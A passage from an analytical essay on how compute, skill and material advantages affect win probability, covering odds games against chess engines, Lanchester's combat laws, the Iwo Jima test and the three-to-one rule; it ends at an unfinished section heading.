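The percentages are expected scores. The last row probably understates the value of deeper search a little. At the highest setting, Braun's program examined up to sixteen lines at once, which is faster but makes each search less effective. Even so, all four values of m are close to or below that of a raffle.

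In Hex and Connect Four, extra compute also stops helping once a program plays perfectly, so a player with ten times as much compute as a perfect rival still only breaks even. On the 9 × 9 Hex board, random and perfect play are 2,000 Elo points apart. At 500 points per tenfold increase in compute, that gap corresponds to about 10,000 times as much compute. Outside that range, m is zero. Within it, Jones looked for sudden jumps, which might have meant that a program had found some key insight, and saw none. Other games do not follow the pattern at all. *AlphaZero Neural Scaling and Zipf's Law* (2024) describes cases in which larger networks fail to improve.

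More compute in one place can make up for less in another, up to a point. In Hex, Jones found that ten times more training made up for about fifteen times less search during play. If ten times the training adds 500 points, then ten times the search adds about 425, or m = 1.06. But Braun also trained a compressed network with 13 times fewer parameters, and with 100,000 searches per move it reached only 2,873, less than the full network reached with 1,000.

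### An extra queen against a better player

In the contests so far, both sides began with the same pieces. When chess players differ greatly in skill, the stronger one can start with a piece missing. This traditional handicap is called giving odds, and it lets us measure how much skill makes up for missing material.

The blogger titotal tried it in 2023 against Stockfish 14, in *When do "brains beat brawn" in Chess?* Titotal had a rating of about 1,100 on the scale of FIDE, the international chess federation, and Stockfish had an estimated 3,549. The formula gives the human one win in 1.3 million games. This extrapolates far beyond any data, and titotal thought the real chance was even lower, about that of stumbling on a bug in the program.

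With Stockfish missing its queen, titotal won nine games out of ten. With two bishops missing, the first four games went loss, win, loss, win. With a rook missing, titotal lost about 20 games before getting a draw and needed about 30 more to win one, a success rate of roughly 2 per cent. A few games with a knight missing were hopeless. These samples are small, and two wins in four games is compatible with almost any true chance of winning, but the results still suggest clearly enough that an extra queen took a player from practically no chance to being the favourite.

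By the usual count, in which a pawn is worth 1, a knight or bishop 3, a rook 5 and a queen 9, each side starts with 39 points. An extra queen therefore gives an advantage of 39 to 30, or 30 per cent, while two extra bishops give 18 per cent and an extra rook 15 per cent. Two bishops are worth only one point more than a rook, yet titotal's results fell from a half with the two-bishop advantage to one in fifty with the rook advantage. This is partly because a rook starts in a corner and does little until late in the game, so Stockfish had practically its full force in the opening.

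titotal's method with the extra queen was to avoid blunders and exchange pieces whenever possible. If both sides lose their bishops and knights, the count goes from 39 against 30 to 27 against 18. The difference is still 9 points, but the advantage has grown from 30 to 50 per cent. Under a difference form in material such exchanges would change nothing, so the old advice to trade pieces when ahead fits the ratio form better. Exchanges also leave fewer tactical possibilities to overlook, which helps the weaker player for a different reason.

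The grandmaster Larry Kaufman, whom titotal quotes, estimated how many rating points an extra knight is worth at different levels of play. A player with an extra knight has a material advantage of 39 to 36, or 8 per cent. Kaufman's estimates give the expected score when the players are otherwise equal, and from that we can work out m, the steepness of the curve for material.

| Level of play | Value of a knight in rating points | Expected score with the extra knight | m for material |
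|---|---|---|---|
| International master | about 1,000 | 99.7% | 72 |
| 2,400 giving odds to 1,800 | 600 | 97% | 43 |
| 1,800 giving odds to 1,400 | 400 | 91% | 29 |
| 1,400 giving odds to 1,100 | 300 | 85% | 22 |
| 1,100 giving odds to 900 | 200 | 76% | 14 |
| Average eight-year-old | about 50 | 57% | 4 |

The exact values of m depend on a conventional piece count and Kaufman's rough estimates, but the contrast with compute is too large for that to matter much. Ten per cent more compute gives an expected score of at most 53 per cent, while 8 per cent more material practically decides a game between masters. An extra piece is on the board from the first move and becomes more important with every exchange, whereas extra search mostly leads to the same moves a shallower search would have chosen. So m can be near 1 for compute and near 70 for material in the same game.

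The table also shows that m rises with the players' skill. Kaufman explained that weak players lose pieces by mistake so often that starting with one more hardly matters. For the same reason, titotal could lose as a child to a father who played well but had given up his queen. The value of a material lead therefore depends on both its size and whether the side that has it can keep it.

### Engines that learned to play from behind

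Stockfish chooses moves on the assumption that its opponent will find the best replies. That works well from an equal position. When the engine is a queen down, however, every line loses against the best replies, so it has little basis for preferring a line full of traps to one that loses without complications. A player giving odds needs a different style. The grandmaster Matthew Sadler describes it as creating and maintaining tension, often by sacrificing even more material, and considers this much more important than playing the best moves.

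Volunteers working with Leela Chess Zero, an open-source AlphaZero-style engine, built programs for this purpose. According to Kaufman's *One million games by LeelaOddsBots*, they relied for the first year on a setting called contempt, which adjusts the engine's calculations for weaker replies from its opponent. They then trained separate networks for particular handicaps, and these networks were much stronger. The handicaps offered in Leela Chess Zero's *The Leela Piece Odds Challenge* (2024) ranged from a single knight to the queen and both rooks.

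A further gain came from the search itself. The odds engines had a strange defect: beyond a certain point they played worse the longer they searched, because deeper search found the refutation of their own traps. Joshi (2025), in *Search-contempt*, repaired this by treating the two sides differently. The engine examines its own options as thoroughly as before. For each position where the opponent is to move, it stops updating its view of the best reply after a small number of visits, and from then on samples replies in the proportions it had found by that point. The imagined opponent keeps making the mistakes of a quick look, while the engine's own moves get the benefit of a long one. Joshi compared the two methods at queen odds against a fixed opponent:

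| Positions searched per move | Wins with ordinary search | Wins with search-contempt |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 23% | 37% |
| 800 | 35% | 58% |
| 20,000 | 25% | 82% |

If we treat these percentages as expected scores, going from 800 to 20,000 positions gives an m of about −0.15 for ordinary search, which got worse with more compute, and about +0.37 for search-contempt. Joshi reports that switching to search-contempt added about 150 rating points against humans online.

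The best-controlled test against humans took place in Jerusalem on 29 November 2025. Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Tournament in Jerusalem* describes how 19 strong players competed at a chess club, where they were supervised to prevent cheating and offered prize money for wins and draws. Each player had 90 minutes plus 30 seconds per move, while Leela moved at blitz speed and played up to twelve games at once on a single graphics card. In the 31 games Leela played without a rook, it won 18, drew 8 and lost 5 against players with an average rating of 2,166.

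That result corresponds to a performance rating of 2,321, the rating at which a player would be expected to score as Leela did. With only 31 games, the error range is about 2,220 to 2,460. Twelve of the 17 players at rook odds were between 12 and 23 years old, and young players are often better than their ratings. No single rating describes Leela well, because it performed better against stronger opponents. Its performance rating was 2,417 against the titled players, which implies about 2,210 against the rest. The organisers attribute this to the engine's settings, which make it play as if its opponent were strong enough to score half the points. It therefore often allows a draw by repetition after a poor opening, which weaker players accept while stronger ones play on.

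No player beat Leela at rook odds with an accuracy below 97 per cent, as Stockfish later measured it, and some lost with 90 to 92 per cent. An extra rook is a winning advantage in principle, but the players had to defend it for the whole game, and one serious error followed by a few small ones was usually enough to lose the advantage.

The tournament also led to new estimates of what the pieces are worth at the start of a game. With a pawn at 1, a missing knight counts as 3, a bishop as 3.5, a rook as 4 and a queen as 8. On this scale two bishops are worth 7, which is close to a queen and far more than a rook. That would explain much of what is puzzling about titotal's results.

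### Thinking time

In blitz games with three minutes per player plus two seconds per move, Leela played without a rook and won 39 games, drew 11 and lost 9 against grandmasters in the world's top 50, whose ratings averaged 2,714. That is a performance rating of 2,909, almost 600 points above the Jerusalem figure. *Hikaru completes trilogy with Leela* (Kaufman, 2025) reports that the American grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura lost to Leela in blitz by 14 to 2 when he started with an extra knight and by 9½ to 4½ when he started with an extra rook. He drew an even faster match with an extra queen. The two blitz scores suggest that a rook is worth about 200 rating points more than a knight.

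In a 60-move game, each player gets two hours under the Jerusalem time limit and five minutes under the blitz limit, a ratio of 24 to 1. If that difference is worth 600 points, tenfold thinking time adds about 435, and m for human thinking time is about 1.1. The usual estimate for the gap between slow and fast chess, 500 points, gives an m of 0.9. Extra thinking time apparently helps a human about as much as extra compute helped the Hex programs, though the two groups of grandmasters and club players were not the same people.

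Leela Chess Zero's *Leela Odds Challenges on Lichess* (2026) describes a larger contest, held in March 2026 on the chess site Lichess. Kaufman, who runs the engines on his home computers, offered $300 to the first titled player to outscore Leela over 30 consecutive games within 16 hours. Leela started each game without its queen, and its opponent started without one knight. At three minutes per game, Leela scored over 86 per cent in the first 300 games, so Kaufman allowed an extra second per move. Masters and grandmasters then played more than 400 further games. Only Jeffery Xiong, whose FIDE blitz rating is above 2,700, outscored Leela, by 20 to 14. The runner-up, Felix Xie, scored 25 to 32, and nobody else came close.

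Leela's performance rating on the FIDE blitz scale was 2,582 in games with an extra second per move and more than 100 points higher in games without it. Beating Leela took over 70 moves on average, so the extra second per move added more than a minute to a three-minute game.

| Handicap | Time limit | Human rating needed to break even | Games behind the estimate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Two knights | Slow | about 2,000 | 5 |
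| Rook | Slow | about 2,400 | 31 |
| Knight | Slow | about 2,600 | 2 |
| Queen | Blitz | close to 2,400 | online play |
| Queen for knight | Blitz | about 2,600 | over 400 |
| Rook | Blitz | about 2,900 | 59 |

Kaufman's figures for slow games rest as much on his judgement as on measurement. In the five Jerusalem games with two knights missing, Leela's performance rating was only 1,743, but he raised the estimate because three of its opponents were underrated juniors. A strong grandmaster is rated about 2,600 and an international master about 2,400.

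Some chess programmers consider fast games poor evidence. In the forum thread *Queen for Knight challenge*, which contains Kaufman (2026), Christopher Whittington objected that players make simple oversights at such speeds, and asked for games of half an hour or more. Kaufman agreed that the engine's performance would drop by several hundred points at long time limits, but he saw little difference between a strong grandmaster playing blitz and a player rated 2,200 with 30 minutes. On that view, a blitz result is valid evidence about a weaker opponent with more time.

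### Who keeps playing

The Leela odds engines had played over a million games online by December 2025, most of them at queen odds. Despite the large sample, Gillen (2025), in *Some data from LeelaPieceOdds*, found reasons to distrust the online results. People who start winning regularly tend to stop or move to a smaller advantage, while people who keep losing find it interesting and carry on. Many also copy Leela's fast play and make more mistakes than they would against a human. A commenter added that players may resign early, since the games are unrated and Leela always accepts a rematch. Gillen guessed that all this inflates the break-even ratings by a couple of hundred points. At the largest handicap, one person who had played more than a thousand games produced a visible spike in the data.

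Selection leads us to underestimate the value of material, as it did with troop numbers in the battle records, because the players who use material well leave the sample.

This slightly affects even the Jerusalem results. The two players who won with an extra rook in the first round moved on to knight odds in the second, so they could not add to the human wins at rook odds. If both had played again with the extra rook and won, Leela's performance would have been about 30 points lower. The 59 blitz games against top grandmasters are more susceptible, since those players chose when to play and when to stop. Subtracting 200 points, as Gillen's guess would suggest, leaves about 2,700, still the level of the world's top 50.

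### Skill against material, 2023 to 2025

titotal's ten games put Stockfish without a queen at a performance rating of about 720, and the rook games put it at roughly 1,780. By the end of 2025, Leela performed at 2,321 without a rook in slow games. Without a queen it was a match for players close to international master level in blitz, which would be perhaps 1,800 in slow chess if the same 600 points apply. The gain is then about 500 points at rook odds and 1,000 at queen odds. These numbers compare one amateur's casual games with a tournament of masters, so they are very rough. But the Leela project's own records point the same way. Leela Chess Zero's *Update on playing with piece odds against Lc0 on Lichess* put the early queen-for-knight engine at about 2,250 on the Lichess scale in rapid games, and Kaufman's estimate for blitz in 2026 was about 2,800. Some of that rise comes from the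 faster games.

Stockfish was already far stronger than any human in 2023, so a lack of ordinary chess skill cannot explain its poor results without a queen. Results improved because people built engines for the unequal game. In Joshi's table, deeper search, which wins more games from an equal start, won fewer without a queen. A rating earned in even contests therefore does not tell us how much material a player can give up and still win. titotal's result was correct for Stockfish, but it was only a lower bound on what superior skill can overcome, and nobody knows how close the present engines are to the upper limit.

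Material still mattered. At the same speed, humans need a higher rating to hold a rook's advantage than a queen's, and with perfect play they would win at any of these handicaps. Humans can also prepare for the unequal game. Most players in the March 2026 challenge had practised at the faster speed before trying the slower one, and Xiong, who lost more than he won on his first day, said that his many earlier games against the queen-odds engine had helped him. We can't tell from chess whether a war or a technological race leaves either side time for that kind of practice.

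## Lanchester's linear and square laws, and their test at Iwo Jima

Lanchester proposed his equations in 1914 to explain why commanders should concentrate their forces. In both versions, the linear law and the square law, losses on both sides favour the stronger army, much as exchanging pieces does in chess, but the two laws differ in how much concentration helps. If an army of 1,100 fights an equally good army of 1,000 until the smaller one is wiped out, the larger has 100 soldiers left under the linear law and about 458 under the square law.

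### Aimed fire and area fire

Suppose that all the soldiers on both sides can see the enemy, and that each of them aims at one opponent and turns to another after a hit. An army's losses per day then depend only on how many enemies are shooting at it. If A and B are the numbers on each side, and a and b are their qualities (the number of enemies one soldier puts out of action per day), then

dA/dt = −bB

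dB/dt = −aA

Dividing the first equation by the second and rearranging gives aA dA = bB dB. If we integrate both sides, we find a quantity that stays the same for the whole battle:

aA² − bB² = constant

This is the square law. If the constant is positive, B reaches zero first, so the winner is the side with the larger product of quality and squared numbers. For 1,100 against 1,000 at equal quality, the constant is 210,000 (in units of a), and its square root, 458, is the number of survivors on the winning side. The stronger army's advantage grows during the battle. When the weaker army is down to 500, the stronger has 678, and when the weaker is down to 100, the stronger has 469, a force ratio of nearly five to one.

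Now suppose that neither side can see individual targets and both fire into the area where they believe the enemy to be. A shell is twice as likely to hit somebody if twice as many people occupy the area. Losses therefore depend on both numbers:

dA/dt = −bAB

dB/dt = −aAB

The same steps now give aA − bB = constant, which is the linear law. *A Generalization of Lanchester's Model of Warfare* (2021) calls the two cases aimed and unaimed fire. Duels also lead to the linear law, because soldiers waiting behind cannot help those fighting, so equally good armies lose the same number of men whatever their sizes. *Modeling Competitive Dynamics with Heterogeneous Lanchester Equations* (2019) associates the law with combat under "ancient conditions".

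Under both laws, the larger of two armies of equal quality is certain to win, whether it is 10 per cent larger or ten times the size. Hirshleifer was referring to this certainty when he remarked that Lanchester's model is the ratio form with an infinite m. A bigger numerical advantage reduces the winner's losses only under the square law. The table gives the winner's losses in destroying an army of 1,000.

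| Law | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Linear | 1,000 | 1,000 | 1,000 |
| Square | 642 | 268 | 50 |

The square law also makes lopsided battles short. If one soldier takes ten days on average to put an enemy out of action, the three battles last about 15 days, five and a half days and one day.

In 1962, S. J. Deitchman modelled guerrilla warfare as a mixed case in which only one side is hidden. The ambushers use aimed fire, while their victims can only fire into the area. Suppose ten ambushers hide among 1,000 possible positions, and a hundred soldiers in the open shoot at those positions at random. If everyone shoots at the same rate and with the same accuracy, the ambushers kill all hundred soldiers and lose five men.

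### Numbers against quality

Under the linear law, a side outnumbered three to one needs three times the enemy's quality to break even. Under the square law it needs nine times the quality, because it has a third as many soldiers and each of them draws fire from three enemies, so lasts only a third as long. Each soldier therefore has to kill nine times as fast. By the same law, a side outnumbered ten to one would need a hundred times the enemy's quality.

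Writers on drones have used this to argue for mass. *Drones and the changing character of war*, a US Army War College article, names two theories that govern mass on the battlefield, Lanchester's laws and one about exchanges of missiles. A 2026 RAND report on AI and future warfare, by Zachary Burdette and six colleagues, applies the square law to aircraft. According to ScienceBlog's *The Next War Will Be Won by Whoever Has the Most Expendable Robots*, the report starts from the Me 262, a German jet fighter that in 1945 was about nine times as lethal as the propeller-driven American P-51D Mustang. Three times as many Mustangs would have cancelled that advantage. The RAND analysts suggest that nine to one is probably about the largest lead in quality anyone can gain over a sophisticated opponent.

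ScienceBlog illustrates this with 300 autonomous fighters against 950 cheaper drones, where each fighter is nine times as lethal as a drone. The fighters' strength is 9 × 300², or 810,000, and the drones' is 950², or 902,500, so the drones win with about 304 left.

A fighter nine times as lethal as a drone kills nine drones for each fighter lost only when the numbers are equal. In this battle the exchange ratio starts at 2.8 drones per fighter, falls as the fighters become scarcer, and averages 2.2. So a historical exchange ratio does not directly measure a quality advantage. If jets destroyed nine opponents for each loss while they were outnumbered, the square law would imply that they were more than nine times as good.

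The result also depends heavily on the choice of law. Under the linear law, the fighters have a strength of 2,700 against 950, so they destroy every drone and keep 194 aircraft. Even under the square law, the fighters win if they can avoid meeting all the drones together. Against ten successive groups of 95, they would lose about 17 aircraft in total. The drones have the advantage only if nearly all of them can find the fighters and attack at the same time.

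According to an estimate in ScienceBlog, a crewed Chinese J-20 costs 4.7 times as much as a robotic fighter similar to the experimental XQ-58 Valkyrie. For the price of 300 J-20s, a government could then buy about 1,400 robots. That is more than the 900 needed to offset a ninefold lead in quality under the square law, but only about half of the 2,700 needed under the linear law. RAND's more cautious findings, listed in Homeland Security News Wire's *How Artificial Intelligence Could Reshape Four Essential Competitions in Future Warfare*, are that cheap uncrewed systems could gain a growing cost advantage for some applications, while the most sophisticated weapons keep important roles.

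Real forces mix many kinds of weapons. OwnYourAI's *Modeling Warfare Between Different Kinds of Military Equipment* summarises a simulation with nine types on each side, including tanks, artillery, aircraft and submarines, some using aimed fire and some unaimed. A side that is 5 per cent stronger overall eliminates all nine enemy types and keeps some of every type of its own except armoured personnel carriers. Similarly, the simple square law predicts that a side with 5 per cent more of everything would finish with 30 per cent of its force.

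Changing the mix had large effects. When the stronger side had no planes or helicopters, it lost almost everything. When it still had no aircraft but three times the air defences, it won again. The kill rates are illustrative, not estimated from combat, so the simulation shows how the equations behave but is of little use for understanding an actual war. It also leaves out drones, electronic warfare and ammunition shortages.

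### When each shot is random

The equations treat losses as a smooth flow, but soldiers fall one at a time and partly by luck. In the random version of the square law, with equal quality, the next casualty comes from side A with probability B/(A + B), where A and B are the numbers still fighting on each side. Mathematicians call this the OK Corral problem, after the 1881 gunfight, and John Kingman analysed it in *Stochastic aspects of Lanchester's theory of warfare* (2002). One gunman facing two equally good ones has to get the first hit, with a chance of one in three, and then win an even duel, so his chance of winning is one in six. Against ten opponents it is about one in 40 million.

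For larger armies, the calculation is easier if we treat each army as losing soldiers independently, with a random wait before each loss that averages as many minutes as the army has soldiers left. This gives the same probability, B/(A + B), provided the waits are memoryless, like the wait for a radioactive atom to decay. The army that lasts longer wins. An army of 100 lasts on average 100 + 99 + … + 1 minutes, or 5,050, and an army of 110 lasts 6,105. These averages grow roughly with the square of the army's size, as in the square law.

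The two lifetimes have standard deviations of 582 and 671 minutes, and their difference has a standard deviation of 888 minutes. The larger army's lead of 1,055 minutes is therefore 1.19 standard deviations, which gives it an 88 per cent chance of winning on a normal curve. For 11 against 10, the normal curve gives 64 per cent and an exact calculation gives 65 per cent. The random linear law is simpler, because when the two sides are of equal quality, the next casualty is equally likely to come from either.

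| Forces | Random linear law | Random square law |
|---|---|---|
| 11 against 10 | 59% | 65% |
| 110 against 100 | 76% | 88% |
| 1,100 against 1,000 | 98.5% | over 99.9% |
| 20 against 10 | 97% | over 99.9% |

When the two sides are nearly equal, the random square law behaves like a ratio form with m equal to about twice the square root of the number of soldiers on each side. That makes m about 6 for armies of 10, 20 for armies of 100 and 62 for armies of 1,000, so Hirshleifer's infinite m is the limit as armies grow. A side with 10 per cent more soldiers wins nine times in ten once the smaller side has about 116. In large battles, luck has a noticeable effect only when the sides are very closely matched. If two armies of exactly 1,000 fight to the end, the smooth equations predict that both are wiped out together, whereas in the random version the winner typically has around 185 men left.

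The contest between drones and fighters is close in this sense, because 950 is less than 6 per cent above the break-even number of 900. With random shots, the drones win about 92 per cent of the time, not "every time" as ScienceBlog writes.

This all assumes that each shot's luck is independent of the others, so that good and bad luck average out over thousands of shots. *The Wiener Path Integral Interpretation of the 3:1 Combat Rule* (2025) lists sources of chance that do not average out this way, including weather, errors of judgement, equipment failures and intelligence. A storm or a captured plan affects a whole army at once. *A Robust Decision Making Framework for Optimal Strategy Selection in Warfare* (2022) simulates the aimed-fire model both with independent luck and with luck that strongly favours one side when it goes against the other.

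A rough calculation shows how much shared luck could matter. Suppose the two sides' relative quality on the day typically differs from its expected value by a factor of 1.5 in either direction. Under the square law, a side with 10 per cent more troops then wins only about 68 per cent of the time, even when the armies are very large. If the factor is 3, a side with 10 per cent more troops wins 57 per cent of the time, and a side with twice as many wins 90 per cent. Hwang's estimate for the Second World War implies very similar figures of 58 and 91 per cent.

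His estimate for the early battles is harder to explain. A side with a two-to-one edge won only 62 per cent of the time. To match that rate, luck and unmeasured quality would typically have to shift the balance by a factor of about a hundred under the square law, or about ten under the linear law. Commanders' choice of which battles to accept may partly explain the low rate.

### Armies that stop before the last man

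Few armies fight until nobody is left. If both sides give up after losing the same fraction of their men, the winner under either law is the same as in a fight to the end. The winner can change if one side tolerates a smaller fraction of losses. Suppose an army of 1,100 withdraws once it has lost 10 per cent, while an army of 1,000 will fight to the last man. Under the square law, the larger army withdraws when it is down to 990 men, and the smaller army wins with 878 left.

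To win on those terms, it would need a starting force ratio of about 2.3 to 1 under the square law and 10 to 1 under the linear law. If it tolerated losses of 30 per cent, it would need 1.4 to 1 under the square law and 3.3 to 1 under the linear law. An army that is more willing to accept losses can therefore beat a considerably larger one, and this willingness can't be inferred beforehand from an army's size or quality.

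### Iwo Jima

The best-known test of the square law uses the battle for Iwo Jima, a Japanese island that American forces invaded on 19 February 1945. J. H. Engel published the test in 1954, and *Revisiting Engel's Verification of Lanchester's Square Law* (Stymfal, 2022) repeated it. The Americans landed 54,000 men on the first day, 6,000 on the third and 13,000 on the sixth. About 21,500 Japanese defended the island, and after 36 days practically none were left. American records list daily numbers of killed, wounded and missing, but no such record exists for the Japanese.

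Engel needed two numbers, one for each side's quality. He divided the total Japanese losses by the sum of the daily American strengths and found that one American put 0.0106 Japanese out of action per day. He used that figure to reconstruct the Japanese strength day by day, then compared this strength with the American losses over the first 29 days. He found that one Japanese soldier put 0.0544 Americans out of action per day, about five times the American rate. The resulting curve follows the American strength closely, and is never off by more than about 800 men in the daily figures that Stymfal lists.

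Given these two values, under the square law, the Americans needed a force ratio of about 2.3 to 1, or 48,700 men, to offset their fivefold quality disadvantage. They had 73,000 in all. The first 54,000 would have won without reinforcements, but with about 30,700 casualties, nearly 10,000 more than the roughly 21,000 the Americans suffered. Under the linear law, the reinforcements would not have reduced American casualties.

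Engel judged the fit by eye, while Stymfal measured it with R-squared, where 1 is a perfect match, and fitted other laws to the same data. One was the logarithmic law, under which a side's losses depend only on its own numbers, as they might from disease or from shelling so heavy that every extra man is another target. Another was Jerome Bracken's general formula, in which a side's losses depend on the enemy's strength to the power p and its own strength to the power q. This formula gives the square law when p = 1 and q = 0, the linear law when both are 1, and the logarithmic law when p = 0 and q = 1.

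| Model | Quality of one Japanese soldier relative to one American | R-squared |
|---|---|---|
| Square law, Engel's values | 5.1 | 0.9937 |
| Square law, best fit | 5.1 | 0.9944 |
| Linear law, best fit | 1.0 | 0.9027 |
| Logarithmic law, best fit | not comparable | 0.9414 |
| Bracken's formula, best fit (p = 1.05, q = 0) | 5.4 | 0.9946 |

The square law scores best, and a search over p and q ended almost exactly on it. But Stymfal also found a wide range of other exponents with scores above 0.99. He attributes this to the missing Japanese records, which left each model free to give Japanese troop strength almost any path between 21,500 and roughly zero. That freedom also lets the estimates of quality in the second column differ widely. Under the square law one defender had the firepower of five attackers, while under the linear law the two were equal.

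The scores also overstate how well the models fit. Stymfal's program computes R-squared from a regression of the actual strengths on the modelled ones, so a curve with the right shape scores well even if it lies at the wrong level, and the linear law's curve does run below the actual American strength. The two landings of reinforcements also create large jumps that every model reproduces automatically. Johnson (1989) points out in *Lanchester's Square Law in Theory and Practice* that Engel tested his model on the same data he had used to estimate its two parameters. Robert Samz repeated the analysis in 1972 with a more realistic timetable for the first day's landings, and the square law fitted just as well, which gives some reassurance about the data but does not answer Johnson's objection.

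The square law's mechanism is also a problem, because it assumes that every American on the island was shooting. Yet in Stymfal's account, dividing their forces between two fronts in the first four days did not hurt the Americans, because the front line had no room for more men. If most of the 73,000 were waiting behind the line, the law may fit closely more because the garrison shrank steadily than because the Americans concentrated their fire. Stymfal also says that this kind of battle, a continuous fight to the death in which attacker and defender never change roles, is extremely rare.

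### Other battles

Most other tests have gone against the square law. D. Willard, in a 1962 study of land battles from 1618 to 1905, asked how the ratio of casualties varies with the force ratio. Fain (1977), in *The Lanchester Equations and Historical Warfare*, describes his method. On logarithmic scales, the casualties a side inflicts for each one it suffers should rise with its numerical advantage at a slope of 1 under the square law, and should not vary with it at all under the linear law. (Fain's text assigns the values 0 and 1 to the laws the other way round.)

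Willard's slopes ranged from −0.27 to −0.87, with most around −0.5. At −0.5, an army twice the size of its enemy suffers about 1.4 times the enemy's casualties. This fits neither of Lanchester's laws. The slope lies between those of the linear law and the logarithmic law, which has a slope of −1.

Fain analysed 60 engagements in Italy in 1943 and 1944, most of them lasting two or three days. She expected the equations to do better in such short fights than in long battles with pauses, but the slope was −0.59. When she replaced headcounts with combat-power scores, which allow for weapons, terrain and morale, the slope rose to +0.47, about halfway between the linear and square laws. Even then the correlation was only 0.30, so the scores accounted for about 9 per cent of the variation in casualty ratios.

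In a 1966 study of the American Civil War, which Johnson summarises, Herbert Weiss found that in small battles the side with more men tended to lose fewer, as the square law predicts. In battles with more than 15,000 troops on both sides, each side lost men roughly in proportion to its own numbers. Weiss thought that a growing force becomes an easier target while its firepower levels off.

Under the logarithmic law, each army loses a fixed percentage of its men per day, whatever the force ratio. If each gives up after losing a certain fraction of its men, even a ten-to-one numerical advantage does not change which gives up first.

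Johnson looked for the square law where conditions should have favoured it, at the US Army's National Training Center. Battalions fight mock battles there in open desert, where aimed fire is feasible and training devices show when somebody has been hit. Johnson concluded that an exponential law, his name for the logarithmic one, suited the results better. He attributed this to suppression, because soldiers under fire take cover and stop shooting, whereas under the square law every survivor fires at full rate until the end.

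Later studies had daily figures for both sides. In *Validating Lanchester's square law and other attrition models*, Hartley and Helmbold (1995) tested the square law on data from the Inchon–Seoul campaign of the Korean War. A single square-law battle with constant qualities did not fit the data. Three successive square-law battles of six or seven days each did, but three battles with a constant number of casualties per day fitted just as well. Hartley and Helmbold concluded that the square law was neither proven nor disproved and that a verdict would require data on more battles.

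Studies of the German offensive in the Ardennes in 1944 and the battle of Kursk in 1943 were no more conclusive. According to Stymfal's survey, Bracken found in 1995 that the linear law fitted the Ardennes best. R. D. Fricker then reanalysed the campaign and found that neither law fitted well. In his best model, each side's losses rose with the cube of its own strength and did not depend on the enemy's. Thomas Lucas and Turker Turkes examined both battles in 2004 and reported that none of the basic laws fitted well and none consistently beat the others.

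Christopher Lawrence, who directs the Dupuy Institute, the military research group that compiled much of this data, considers the question settled. In the institute's *Lanchester equations have been weighed*, he counts nine tests since 1975, eight of them independent of his group, and none that established the square law. He rejects the equations for land combat. His list starts too late to include Engel's result, the main evidence for the square law. The institute is also not neutral, since Trevor Dupuy's organisation had its own method of predicting battles. But the failures are hard to dismiss, because most of the people who reported them had no connection to the institute or to Dupuy's organisation.

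### A different law for each phase

Defenders of the equations reply that nobody should expect one law to cover a whole campaign. Bracken expected the square law to hold where both sides concentrate their forces, and the linear law where a campaign consists of many small engagements in which the larger army usually has no local advantage. Willard had noted that a large battle is made up of smaller fights, some following one law and some the other.

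There is some evidence for this. Fain sorted her 60 engagements by how well the defenders had prepared and found that attackers on a fortified position suffered losses by the square law and defenders by the linear law. This matches Deitchman's ambush, in which only one side can see its targets. In Fain's attacks on fortified positions, the defender's killing rate was almost three times the attacker's. The pattern reversed for less elaborate defences, and both sides followed the square law in delaying actions. Fain called these conclusions very tentative, and she chose between the laws partly by judgement. In 2004 Lucas and John Dinges divided Kursk into its historical phases, counted only combat units, and found that the linear law fitted best.

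But each new phase adds parameters, and a model with enough parameters will fit almost anything. For example, three phases of constant casualties, which ignore both sides' strength, fit the Korean data as well as three square-law battles did. Fain mentions an earlier study of Korean battles that predicted casualties to within 1 to 13 per cent when the simulated units followed the tactics of the real ones. However, the method of calculating the killing rates had forced the model to match the record at the beginning and end of each battle.

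Phases are also much easier to identify after a battle. A planner who wants to know whether 950 drones will beat 300 fighters has to decide in advance which law will apply, and the predicted winner depends on that choice. The National Academies have described the simple equations with constant coefficients as largely irrelevant to the US Defense Department's combat modelling, which uses computer simulations. But Johnson found that the simulations of the 1980s still relied on Lanchester's equations to calculate losses, so using a simulation does not by itself solve the problem.

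## The three-to-one rule and the defence of West Germany

Many military planners use the three-to-one rule, which is simpler than Lanchester's equations. Under this rule, an attacker needs three times the defender's strength to win. In the 1980s, American scholars argued over whether the rule meant that NATO, the Western alliance, could stop an invasion of West Germany by the Soviet-led Warsaw Pact.

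The rule may go back to the American Civil War, according to the Dupuy Institute, and people have since used it to make several different claims. As a planning rule, it means a general should not attack with less than a three-to-one advantage. In its 2014 manual FM 6-0, the US Army stated it as a probability, writing that defenders have historically had a better than even chance against an attacker with "approximately three times their equivalent strength". If that is true, three to one is not enough to make the attacker's victory likely. In 1992 RAND, a research organisation that works for the US military, used the rule to mean that both sides lose the same fraction of their forces when the attacker has three to one against prepared defences in mixed terrain.

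The Dupuy Institute compares RAND's version of the rule with those in older US Army manuals, where the casualty figures differ for the same force ratio. If 30,000 men attack 10,000 and the defender loses 1,000, the attacker loses 3,000 under RAND's version, 1,000 under a 1967 rule for armoured forces, and about 330 under a 1958 rule.

Equal fractional losses make a battle even only if both armies give up after losing the same fraction of their forces. In *Aggregation, Disaggregation, and the 3:1 Rule in Ground Combat*, Davis (1995) interprets RAND's break-even point as a 50–50 chance of winning, which brings it close to the Army's version.

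Each version describes a single point, and a curve from strength to victory needs a steepness as well. Suppose that three to one does give the attacker an even chance. In the ratio form, the attacker's odds are then (F/3)^m, where F is the force ratio, and the rule leaves m open:

| Decisiveness parameter | 1.1 to 1 | 2 to 1 | 3 to 1 | 10 to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| m = 1 | 27% | 40% | 50% | 77% |
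| m = 3.42 | 3% | 20% | 50% | 98% |
| m = 10 | under 0.01% | 2% | 50% | near certain |

Under Lanchester's square law, a break-even ratio of three to one implies that each defender has nine times the quality of each attacker. If shots are random, three attackers then beat one defender 45 per cent of the time, and four attackers win 62 per cent of the time. Against 100 defenders, 270 attackers win about 6 per cent of the time, 300 win 48 per cent and 330 win 93 per cent. Around the three-to-one ratio, the attacker's chance of winning therefore rises much more sharply in a large battle than in a skirmish.

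Kress and Talmor (1999) used random versions of Lanchester's equations to test the rule in several basic combat situations. They found that three to one was reasonable in some situations, but that the attacker needed a lower or higher ratio in others. They warned that their models were a "sterile" abstraction of the battlefield.

### The argument over NATO's front

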